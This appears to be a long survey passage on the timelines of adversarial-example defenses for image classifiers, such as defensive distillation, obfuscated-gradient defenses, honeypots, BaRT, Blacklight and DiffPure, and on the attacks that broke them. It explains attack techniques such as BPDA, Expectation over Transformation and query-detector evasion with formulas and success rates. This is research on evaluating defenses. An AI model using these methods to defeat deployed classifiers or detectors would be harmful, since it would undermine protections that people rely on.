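| Start date | Short attack preprint, 14 July 2016 | Longer attack preprint, 16 August 2016 | Longer attack at IEEE S&P, 22 May 2017 |
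|---|---|---|---|
| Defense preprint, 14 November 2015 | 243 days (8.0 months) | 276 days (9.1 months) | 555 days (18.2 months) |
| Defense at IEEE S&P, 24 May 2016 | 51 days (1.7 months) | 84 days (2.8 months) | 363 days (11.9 months) |

The default rule gives 243 days. For the first 192 of them, the defense was available only as a preprint. Carlini and Wagner cite the conference version, and their attack appeared 51 days after the talk, so the conference may have drawn their attention to the defense. If so, 51 days is a better guide to how quickly a capable attacker could break it. But the claim had been public for six months before the talk, and anyone could have attacked it then.

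Whether the break dates to July or August depends on how much an attack has to cover. Carlini and Wagner tested only MNIST in July, while the longer August paper also attacked distilled networks trained on CIFAR-10. The defense's headline figure of less than 0.5% came from MNIST, so the July attack refuted the central claim, and the break should be dated to July. Requiring an attack on both datasets would add 33 days to the time the defense stood.

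Counting from one conference to the other gives 363 days. This conference meets once a year, in May, so the delay between a defense and an attack that both appear there has to be close to a whole number of years, whether the attack took a weekend or ten months. The 555-day figure has the further problem that it starts with a preprint and ends with a presentation.

### Checking the date on a preprint

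Preprint dates are easy to get wrong because authors can replace a paper, and the server then shows the new version by default. The arXiv page for Carlini's attack on Sabre lists three versions at the foot of the abstract, dated 6 May, 27 May and 1 July 2024. The abstract comes from the July version and describes a change to Sabre made after the 6 May version came out, so dating the abstract to 6 May would put the events in the wrong order.

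Other websites may copy only one of the dates. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and lists papers, gives the publication date of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as 22 March 2017, which is when Carlini and Wagner posted their second version, 218 days after the first. Anyone who used that date would calculate a delay of 494 days from the defense's preprint instead of 276.

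The date of a paper's first version can also mislead, if that version did not include the attack on the defense. Papernot and colleagues first posted their paper on black-box attacks in February 2016. Their method attacks the target through a substitute model trained on the labels that the target returns. An early version left defenses outside its scope and listed distillation among the measures that might help. They first reported that the attack could get past such defenses, including distillation, in the version of 7 November 2016. Dating this break to February would place it three months before the defense's presentation and five months before Carlini and Wagner's first attack. The correct date is almost four months after that attack. *The Robust Manifold Defense* presents the same problem, because its material on Defense-GAN was a late addition.

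The break date should be the date of the earliest version that contains the attack, which can be found by opening the paper's old versions. The defense paper needs the same check, because its first version may have made a different claim.

Even the right version's date may be slightly early. arXiv records when a paper is submitted and normally releases it one to three days later, depending on the hour and the day of the week. The distillation preprint has a Saturday date, so readers probably first saw it the following week. The difference hardly matters for a delay of 243 days, but it could change the result by half for a defense broken within a week.

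## Defenses broken before or soon after they were presented

On 1 February 2018, about three months before ICLR 2018 opened, Athalye and colleagues posted attacks on defenses that the conference had just accepted. Thirteen accepted papers were on defenses, and they chose the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine shared one fault, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. Their first abstract lists the total as eight defenses and a later one as nine, but both give seven with the fault, so the February date probably holds for all seven.

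The submissions had been public on OpenReview since the previous autumn. Most of these defenses stood for roughly three months under the default rule, which counts from the first public version to the first public break. They were broken about three months before the conference, so counting from the conference would give a negative delay.

### Obfuscated gradients

In the seven weak defenses, the gradient gave an attacker no useful direction. Defensive distillation had a similar problem, but there training hid the gradient as a side effect. Athalye and colleagues say a defense has *obfuscated gradients* if its design makes the gradient useless, intentionally or not. They describe three ways this happens and how to overcome each.

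Some defenses contain a step that has no usable gradient. One of the nine applied transformations such as JPEG compression to each image before classifying it, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean pictures. Call the transformation g and the classifier f. An attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)) but cannot differentiate g. However, the defender wants the transformed image to look like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

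∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

At each step, the attacker compresses the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version, and changes the uncompressed image in that direction. This is the simplest form of BPDA, the technique that also broke thermometer encoding. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack usually needs more steps than it would with an exact one. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation to compute the model's output, the attack became far weaker or failed. The strongest transformations had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but the attack reduced that to 0%.

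Other defenses add randomness. One resized each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position inside a frame of 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. A change to the image computed for one combination may fail on another. The defense's designers had tested only an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

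But the attacker does not need to try every combination. If t is a random transformation and E means the average over all of them, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a small sample gives a fair estimate of it. At each step, the attacker draws a few new transformations, averages their gradients, and uses the result to adjust the image. This technique, Expectation over Transformation, cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

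The last kind of defense runs a long computation on each image, feeding the output of one round into the next. The gradient has to pass back through every round. If each of 200 rounds shrank it by a fifth, only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of it would remain, and if each round enlarged it by a fifth, it would grow by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid this by finding a function h whose outputs the defense g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searching over z instead of over pixels. The long computation then drops out of the gradient. For Defense-GAN, h is the image generator, but the defense's imperfect search often undid that attack.

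PixelDefend also used a long computation, which replaced each image with a more probable one nearby. BPDA alone broke the defense, reducing its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

| Defense | Why the gradient was useless | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | no usable gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | no usable gradient, some randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
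| Local intrinsic dimensionality | no usable gradient | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0%, on a faulty copy |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | gradient was usable | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | gradient was usable | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

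These figures are for each defense without the adversarial training that some papers added. The attacks did not refute the published claims of the defenses in the last two rows.

Local intrinsic dimensionality is a doubtful entry on this list. It measures how an input is positioned relative to its neighbours, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense. The designers' paper nevertheless argued that the detector would be hard to evade, and reported an adaptive attack that failed. High-confidence adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier evaded the detector. The break belongs in the record because the published claim was false, but an analyst who wants only intended defenses could reasonably leave it out.

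Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a useless gradient that a reader can look for in a defense paper's own results. One sign is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many small steps. Another is that attacks fall short of 100% success even when the attacker may change the image without limit. A third is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search missed.

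### A mistaken break that stood for more than two years

One of the six complete breaks was wrong. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed switching off some of a trained network's neurons at random each time it classifies an image. Strongly active neurons are more likely to stay on. In a layer with activations hⱼ, the defense draws r neurons with replacement, choosing neuron j each time with probability

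pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|,

so neuron j stays on with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The defense scales up the surviving neurons to compensate for the missing ones, and averages the network's output over many passes.

Carlini had rebuilt the defense for the 2018 study and left out the averaging. Without it, the network reached its published clean accuracy of about 83% only when r was twice the width of the layer. Dhillon and colleagues had recommended setting r equal to the width. Doubling r weakened the defense considerably, because it lowered the chance that a neuron of average activity in a wide layer would be off from about 37% to about 14%.

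*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrected the mistake in October 2020. Against the proper version of the defense, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps, and the defense kept its reported accuracy. But 70% of adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded against the defended one, which, as with thermometer encoding, was a sign that the gradient was misleading. Dhillon and Carlini then reduced accuracy to 0.1% with a form of BPDA that takes its directions from the undefended network but checks its progress on the defended one.

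The original team had taken reasonable precautions. They said in their conference talk that they had reproduced each paper's result against its original attack, shown their own results to the defense's authors, and published their code. These steps didn't expose the error at the time, but the public code made it possible to find later. Dhillon and Carlini point out that the need for a different setting should have been a warning.

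The valid break therefore dates from October 2020, so this defense stood for almost three years instead of three months. The longer delay does not show that the defense was strong, because every part of the successful attack was available in February 2018, and researchers who believed the defense had already failed had little reason to attack it again. The case also shows why preprints alone are unreliable start dates. Dhillon and colleagues posted theirs in March 2018, a month after the mistaken break.

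### Ten days for saturated networks

A year before the ICLR study, a defense by Nayebi and Ganguli had been broken faster. They presented it in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, posted on 27 March 2017. Artificial neurons let many tiny changes add up, whereas branches of a biological neuron behave more like switches and ignore small disturbances. Nayebi and Ganguli imitated the biological behavior by adding a training penalty that pushed each artificial neuron towards the flat parts of its response curve, where a small change in input hardly alters the output. Neurons in this state are called saturated.

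They reported that their best saturated network kept 98.45% accuracy on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. An ordinary network of the same design scored 5.62%, and an adversarially trained one scored 83.83%. The saturated network was not trained on adversarial examples. They also reported that it resisted stronger attacks that take many steps.

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (6 April 2017), Brendel and Bethge traced the result to rounding errors. For example, a neuron with the common sigmoid response curve has an output between 0 and 1, and the slope of the curve equals the output times one minus the output. For an input of 20, the output is about 0.999999998. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds that to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero.

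In the saturated network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. The attack shifts an image in the direction of the gradient, so it left those images unaltered, and the reported accuracy "under attack" was mostly accuracy on the original digits.

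Brendel and Bethge reduced the neurons' inputs while computing the gradient. Halving the input in the example from 20 to 10 leaves the output at 0.99995 but raises the slope to about 0.000045, which a computer can represent easily. They used the resulting gradient to alter the images, then gave them to the original saturated network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. The accuracy of a network with a different response curve fell from 98.0% to 8.4% after a similar adjustment to its last layer. Carlini and Wagner had used much the same method on distilled networks nine months earlier, dividing the scores by the temperature.

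Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code and said they could not be certain that their attack would work on the original networks. They also left out the convolutional network, which had the highest claimed accuracy. These are real gaps, but their copies reproduced the defense's apparent robustness before the new attack removed it, and that is the most important check. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021), a later paper that builds on the same idea, accepts that restoring the gradients was enough to defeat the defense. Ten days is therefore a fair figure for the delay.

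### Old attacks on new defenses

Two months after the ICLR study, two of its three researchers, Athalye and Carlini, attacked the two white-box defenses due to appear that June at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference. They needed no new methods for the attacks, which they reported in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Both defenses had been public as preprints since about the turn of the year, and the designers of both had released their code and trained models.

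Pixel Deflection swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones and then smooths the picture. Swapping has no usable gradient, so Athalye and Carlini applied BPDA. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, a tighter limit than the defense's paper had used. They could also make the model give a wrong label of their choice in 97% of cases, counting only images that received that label at least nine times out of ten.

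The other defense, the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, cleans each image with a trained network before classification. Nothing in it is random, and every step has a gradient. Athalye and Carlini ran a standard, unmodified attack through the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy again fell to 0%. They credit a February 2018 preprint by Jonathan Uesato and three colleagues with having already found this defense ineffective, so its break date is February. Both defenses stood for two to three months.

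The denoiser's designers could object that the attacks exceeded their threat model. They used the term "white-box" in their paper but said that their attacks were really *oblivious*, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but not that a defense is present. Athalye and Carlini reply that this assumption has no practical use, because a serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defense. They are right about security, but their attacks do not refute the designers' claim if it is read strictly as a claim about oblivious attackers. The break still seems worth counting because the designers had published their method, but it should be marked as disputed.

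An oblivious attack was enough to defeat a defense presented at NeurIPS in December 2018. Tao, Ma and colleagues had made the defense public that October in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), as a way to detect adversarial photographs of faces. They reasoned that a network should recognise a person from features that people also use, such as the eyes and nose, and that an adversarial image must rely on other features.

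To find the neurons that respond to noses, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed. They also pasted one nose onto many faces and noted which neurons stayed the same. Neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons. Their defense made a copy of the network in which the neurons for noses and other facial features had more influence and the rest had less. If the copy and the original gave different answers about who was in a photograph, the defense rejected it. They reported that it caught 94% of adversarial images from seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary ones. NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, which went to the top 3% of submissions.

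*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, February 2019) described an attack that broke the AmI detector. The attack ignored the defense while making each image. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network assigned that identity with high confidence, and then checked whether the defense's second network agreed. If it did not, he tried another identity. The attack eventually succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 tries, so the detector was more likely to reject an ordinary photograph than an adversarial one.

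Tao and colleagues stated no threat model, but they told Carlini privately that they had meant to allow changes of only 0.01 per pixel, about a third of the usual limit. His attack stayed within that smaller limit. The defense had stood for three to four months.

A later study questioned this break. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reproduced Carlini's result with the setting in the released code, but found that a different setting caught all the same images. The setting, β, controls how much the second network strengthens its chosen neurons. It multiplies each one by

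2.15 − e^(−x/β),

where x measures how active the neuron is. At the default β of 60, a neuron with x = 10 grows by a factor of 1.30. At β = 5, the factor is 2.01, which pulls the two networks much further apart.

This does not show that the defense works. Carlini's images had passed a check against the default setting. An attacker who knew about the change would repeat the search against the new setting, but Ma and colleagues did not. They also did not report how many ordinary photographs the stricter detector rejects. With the default setting, they found that the defense caught only 19% of images from one attack, for which Tao and colleagues had reported 97%. They could match the published figures only by choosing β separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19. A defender cannot choose β this way because they do not know which attack is coming.

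### Seventeen months for the honeypots

Shan, Wenger and colleagues posted a first version of the honeypot defense in April 2019, in the preprint of *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019). Carlini published a break on 15 September 2020, about seventeen months after the preprint and eight weeks before its presentation at CCS, a leading computer-security conference (9 to 13 November 2020).

To plant a weakness, the defender adds a particular pattern of small squares to some training images and teaches the network to give all of them the same label, such as "cat". The network learns the pattern as a shortcut to that label. An attacker who follows the gradient towards "cat" tends to find the shortcut, and the resulting image activates the network's neurons much as the planted pattern does. The defender records the pattern's activity in advance and rejects any image that produces activity too similar to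 it. Shan and colleagues reported that, with a pattern planted for every label, the defense caught at least 94% of adversarial images from each of six attacks while wrongly rejecting 5% of normal images.

The attack in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) tries to make the network choose the wrong label while keeping its neuron activations from resembling those the trap produces. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 for the defense against existing attacks, and Carlini's first attempt cut it to 0.46. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same combination of goals in their own adaptive attack and failed, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

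He then separated the goals of fooling the network and avoiding detection. While the network still gave the right label, each step pushed it towards a wrong one, after removing any part of the change that would make the image easier to detect. Once the label was wrong, each step aimed to avoid detection. The score fell to 0.02, and the detector caught no adversarial images at a setting that allowed 10% false alarms.

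Hiding the recorded activity from the attacker would not have helped. The defense works only if ordinary adversarial examples resemble the trap, so an attacker can estimate which neuron activity to avoid by averaging it over a batch of examples they generate.

Carlini had approached Shan and colleagues after the conference accepted their paper, and they gave him early access to their code. They added his attacks to the final paper, along with a possible remedy that has the detector check a random 5% of the neurons. On MNIST, the remedy reduced one attack's success rate from nearly 90% to 40%. Carlini did not test the amended version, which is why he called the break partial. Shan and colleagues describe the remedy as preliminary, and a 40% success rate for the attack is still far from what they originally claimed. The original defense's delay is therefore measured up to the September date,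 and the amended version is not counted as a new defense.

### Why these breaks came quickly

| Defense | First public | First valid break | Delay | Code available to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated networks | 27 March 2017 | 6 April 2017 | 10 days | none |
| CVPR 2018 defenses | winter 2017–18 | February and spring 2018 | 2–3 months | public |
| Six ICLR 2018 defenses | autumn 2017 | 1 February 2018 | about 3 months | complete for three |
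| Attacks Meet Interpretability | October 2018 | February 2019 | 3–4 months | public |
| Honeypots | April 2019 | 15 September 2020 | about 17 months | shared privately |
| Stochastic activation pruning | autumn 2017 | October 2020 | almost 3 years | public |

Public code helped attackers, but they could break defenses without it. Brendel and Bethge had to rebuild the defense that was broken most quickly from its description, which was fairly easy because its networks were small and classified only handwritten digits. When Athalye and colleagues wrote their study, only three of the seven defenses they reported breaking had complete public code. They rebuilt the rest, and one of those copies was faulty, so missing code seems to have made attackers' results less accurate as well as slowing them down.

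Attackers broke these defenses mostly with familiar methods. A standard attack broke the denoiser without any changes, and an attack that took no account of the defense broke Attacks Meet Interpretability. The honeypots and saturated networks required adjustments to standard methods. The ICLR study introduced the most new technique, but it too adapted older ideas. Expectation over Transformation dates from 2017, and BPDA extends a 2013 method for training networks that contain steps without a gradient. In most of these cases, an attacker could have started on the day the defense appeared.

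Whether anyone attacked a defense depended on very few people. Carlini took part in every break in the table except those of the saturated networks and the first version of the denoiser. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) traces the work back to the ICLR study and reports that he and three colleagues spent two months on thirteen more defenses. In 2024 Carlini also broke Sabre before it was presented. A defense accepted by a prominent conference in these years had a good chance of attracting a skilled attacker within months, while an equally weak one published somewhere obscure might have gone unexamined.

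The short delays therefore depend partly on when these few people were free. All six ICLR defenses share a break date because one team published its results together, though it had probably broken some of them weeks earlier. The honeypot defense lasted more than four times as long as Attacks Meet Interpretability, but Carlini broke it in about two and a half hours once he had the code.

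## Defenses that stood for years or still stand

Some defenses lasted much longer than the typical few months. Generative classifiers stood for about two years. A barrage of random image transformations and a query detector called Blacklight each stood for nearly three. Adversarial training has been public since June 2017 and randomized smoothing since February 2019, and no attack has refuted the central claim of either. A defense may last because it is strong, but it may also last because nobody tried to break it, its code was missing or would not run, or a proper test required too many resources.

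### Generative classifiers

Most image classifiers learn to go straight from an image to a label. A generative classifier learns a separate model of each class, which estimates how probable any given image x would be among images of class y, and then finds the label with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x | c) p(c).

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) proposed using neural networks to model p(x | y). To get a 3 classified as an 8, an attacker would have to make the image probable under the model of 8s. The classifier could also reject any image that is improbable under every class.

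The best version kept 29.7% accuracy on MNIST when a standard many-step attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and 83.9% on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 when the limit was 0.05. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the designers fitted the probability models to the internal features of an ordinary pretrained network instead of raw pixels. They reported clear gains over that network but said they did not claim robustness to every attack.

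The designers also checked for gradient masking, the flaw that had undone defensive distillation. If a defense hides its gradient, attacks that don't use the gradient should do better than attacks that do. Here, an attack that used only the model's output scores did worse, leaving 79.0% accuracy on MNIST compared with 29.7% for the gradient attack, so they concluded that masking was unlikely.

That check can detect a useless gradient but can miss one that is merely hard to follow. In the paper's own results, adding momentum to the many-step attack, so that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones, cut the best version's accuracy from 30.78% to 4.97% on MNIST and from 65.63% to 37.60% on the two-class images. Such large drops from a closely related attack suggest that the gradient was hard to follow and the plain attack was getting stuck.

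Generative classifiers were among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in their preprint of 19 February 2020, two years after the defense's own preprint appeared. Carlini, who took part, wrote that papers in the group argued at length that their defenses did not simply make the attacker's search harder, but that in every case the defense did only that. The two-year figure assumes that the first version of the defense's preprint already made the claim about ten-class CIFAR-10. The published text cites work from 2019, so some of its experiments may have been added later. If the CIFAR-10 claim was one of those additions, it stood for less than two years.

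### The barrage of random transforms

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues beat defenses that apply a random transformation to each image. Their attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to make this averaging much harder by applying many transformations in a row. Their defense, BaRT, draws on 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes. For each image, it picks up to ten at random and applies them in a random order with random settings. Ten transformations can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

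NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that the team's attacks always succeeded against any single transformation used alone. The full barrage kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network of a different design, which the paper describes as a 24-fold improvement. The defense also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to 65%. With ten transformations, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label never succeeded.

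Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with an adaptive attack that combined averaging with BPDA. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient to approximate the transformation's.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel of an imitating network could depend only on input pixels at most 11 pixels away, while the images were 224 pixels wide. A random crop, which cuts out part of a picture and enlarges it, moves many pixels much further. The attack also chained several imitations together, so one bad gradient could spoil the whole calculation. Most of the transformations had exact gradients that an attacker could have used instead.

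Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with 26 transformations and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 and 40 steps per attack:

| How the attacker obtained the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Imitations for most transformations, as in the original test | 52.32% |
| Pretending that every transformation leaves the image unchanged | 36.49% |
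| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% |

So the original method was worse than ignoring the transformations. An adversarially trained network kept 37.10% accuracy on the same dataset at the same limit, which reverses Raff and colleagues' comparison.

This was arguably not a break. The attackers worked on a copy of BaRT because its designers, although they helped with details, could not release the official code or the trained model. The attackers also tested on ten classes instead of ImageNet's thousand, so they did not directly measure the claimed 36%. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2022) still listed BaRT among the few defenses that hold up under tailored attacks, with 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

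That last figure is weaker support than it sounds. It is close to the 29.91% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for their own tuned version of the defense, and they measured 45.30% there for ordinary adversarial training. BaRT's central claim was that it did far better than earlier defenses, and a stronger attack removed that advantage. The case should therefore be recorded as a break, but marked as disputed because the test used a copy of the defense and a smaller dataset.

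The tuned version tested whether better-chosen transformations could rescue the idea. It used only transformations with exact gradients, and an automated search picked their settings. The remaining obstacle was noise, since each random draw gives a somewhat different gradient. For a well-behaved problem, the error after T steps shrinks roughly as

1/T + s/√T,

where s measures how widely the gradient estimates scatter. Halving s reduces the second term as much as taking four times as many steps. Sitawarin and colleagues lowered the scatter by averaging the network's outputs over the random draws before computing the loss, along with two other changes. Their attack cut accuracy on Imagenette to 6.34%, while the older averaging attack had left 70.79%.

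BaRT appeared in the CVPR proceedings in June 2019. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reached arXiv on 18 June 2022. But the work had already appeared at an AAAI workshop at the end of February 2022, as *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* (Sitawarin, 2022), so the delay under the default rule is about 32 months.

### Blacklight

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient directly and has to work out a useful direction by trial. One common method, NES, adds small random patterns uᵢ to the current image and sees which ones raise the model's error:

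gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ, y) uᵢ.

Here n is the number of queries and σ sets the size of the patterns. The attack may send thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users almost never do.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks by comparing each new image with earlier queries. It rounds the image's pixel values, cuts them into overlapping runs and computes a hash of each run, a short code that is the same for identical inputs and unrelated for different ones. Fifty of these codes form the image's fingerprint. If a new image shares more than a set proportion of its fingerprint with any earlier query, from any account, Blacklight flags it and can refuse to answer.

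Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight usually caught an attack within two to six queries and cut the success rate to 0%, even for attackers who kept going after being detected. Their threat model allowed millions of queries, many accounts, and attackers who knew about the defense and adapted to it.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses Blacklight's refusals. Each refusal reveals that the image was too close to an earlier one. The attack first finds roughly how large σ must be for most queries to get an answer. It then runs the usual search with patterns of that size, drawing a new pattern whenever Blacklight refuses one.

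A rough calculation shows why this can work. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight rounded pixel values to steps of 50 on a scale of 0 to 255 and hashed runs of 20 values. If an attacker changes every value by 1, each has about a 2% chance of rounding differently, so about two-thirds of the runs (0.98²⁰) keep their hash. Blacklight refuses a query at a 50% match, so it would refuse this one. But the attacker was allowed changes of up to about 13. At that size, each value has about a 25% chance of rounding differently, and only about 0.3% of the runs keep their hash. The attacker can therefore send images that look alike to a person but share almost no hashes, although the larger changes give a coarser estimate of the gradient.

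Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks in this way. None of the six had succeeded against Blacklight without the adaptation. They tested 100 images each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. The best adapted attack succeeded on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images, with an average of 1,540 queries, and on all of the ImageNet images, with an average of 10,551. It also succeeded on all of the celebrity faces. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost an attacker between $1 and $18 at the prices of commercial image services. Raising Blacklight's sensitivity did not restore its protection.

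They also found that one attack defeated Blacklight on a third of CIFAR-10 images using only small random rotations, shifts and zooms to disguise its queries. When the attack succeeded, it needed two queries on average. Blacklight looks for repetition among queries, so it has little to detect when an attack needs so few.

Blacklight stood for about 33 months, from June 2020 to March 2023. The peer-reviewed version appeared only in August 2022, at the USENIX Security Symposium, so anyone who waited for it before starting an attack took about seven months to break the defense.

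### Diffusion-based purification

In May 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, a defense that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure adds enough noise to an incoming image to mask an attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. They reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, well above what adversarial training of a similar network had achieved.

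Testing that claim takes a lot of computation. Cleaning one image can require running a large network 100 times, and each run is random. An attack that takes 200 steps and averages 20 random runs at each would run the network 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 times per image, and would then have to trace the gradient back through all those runs. Nie and colleagues tested 512 images and saved memory by reconstructing the intermediate results, which can make the gradient slightly wrong.

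In March 2023, ten months after the preprint, Lee and Kim ran an attack with more steps and a more accurate gradient, which reduced the defense's accuracy to about 47%. That drop of more than 20 points counts as a break under the overstatement rule, but the defense still helped, because an undefended network's accuracy would have fallen to almost zero.

According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues broke diffusion-based purification by computing the gradients correctly and sampling enough of the defense's randomness. The attack succeeded even when the defense cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri attributes the earlier, higher robustness figures to approximate gradients and too few random draws. Approximate gradients had also inflated BaRT's reported robustness.

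### Adversarial training

Madry and colleagues posted their version of adversarial training in June 2017. Earlier versions had trained on examples from a single-step attack, and the resulting models could still fail against stronger ones. Madry and colleagues stated the goal as an optimization problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the worst change δ the attacker may make to an image, and the outer minimum sets the network's parameters θ so that even this change does little harm. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it with several steps of a gradient attack. Every training step requires a new attack on the current network, which makes training many times slower. But the trained network is an ordinary one, with no random step, filter or detector that might hide the gradient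 from an attacker.

Madry and colleagues claimed 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with changes of up to 8/255. In February 2018 Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. In 2020 AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, lowered the accuracy of the Madry team's public model from 47.04% to 44.04%. Sitawarin and colleagues reported 45.30% in 2022, but they had trained their own network, so the higher figure doesn't show that the defense had improved since 2020. Accuracy fell by at most about three points in these tests, far less than the ten that the overstatement rule requires.

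Researchers have since improved adversarial training with larger networks and much more training data, and the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard uses it.

Later attacks could still lower these figures. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high accuracy on a leaderboard may reflect a strong defense or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack gives no way to tell which. They built new combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 defenses not used in the design. When the attacks were limited by the largest change to any pixel, they matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13. This is a reason to expect further small corrections. A collapse like BaRT's seems much less likely for Madry and colleagues' original model, since many attackers using different methods have got results within a few points of one another.

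Some variants have held up less well. Talluri cites a 2025 study that found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings and so appear more robust than it is. A record should therefore list each variant separately.

The surviving claim is also narrow. It covers only changes within one limit on one measure of size, and even on CIFAR-10, the original model gets more than half of attacked images wrong. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on the Euclidean size of the change, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. Talluri reports a 2023 benchmark of 16 models in which accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging of nine kinds of attack.

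### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave randomized smoothing its standard form in February 2019. They start with any classifier f, run it on many copies of an image with different random noise added, and return the most common answer. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives the winning class with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then no change to the image with a Euclidean size below

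R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies. Most of the copies that f might receive after the change are ones it could have received before, so each class's share of the votes can change only slightly. For any f, the proof gives the largest shift in votes that a change of a given size could cause, and it requires no assumption about how the attacker searches.

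The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically one in a thousand. Sampling also limits how large R can be. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude at that confidence level only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives R ≈ 3.8σ. More noise would allow a larger R, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

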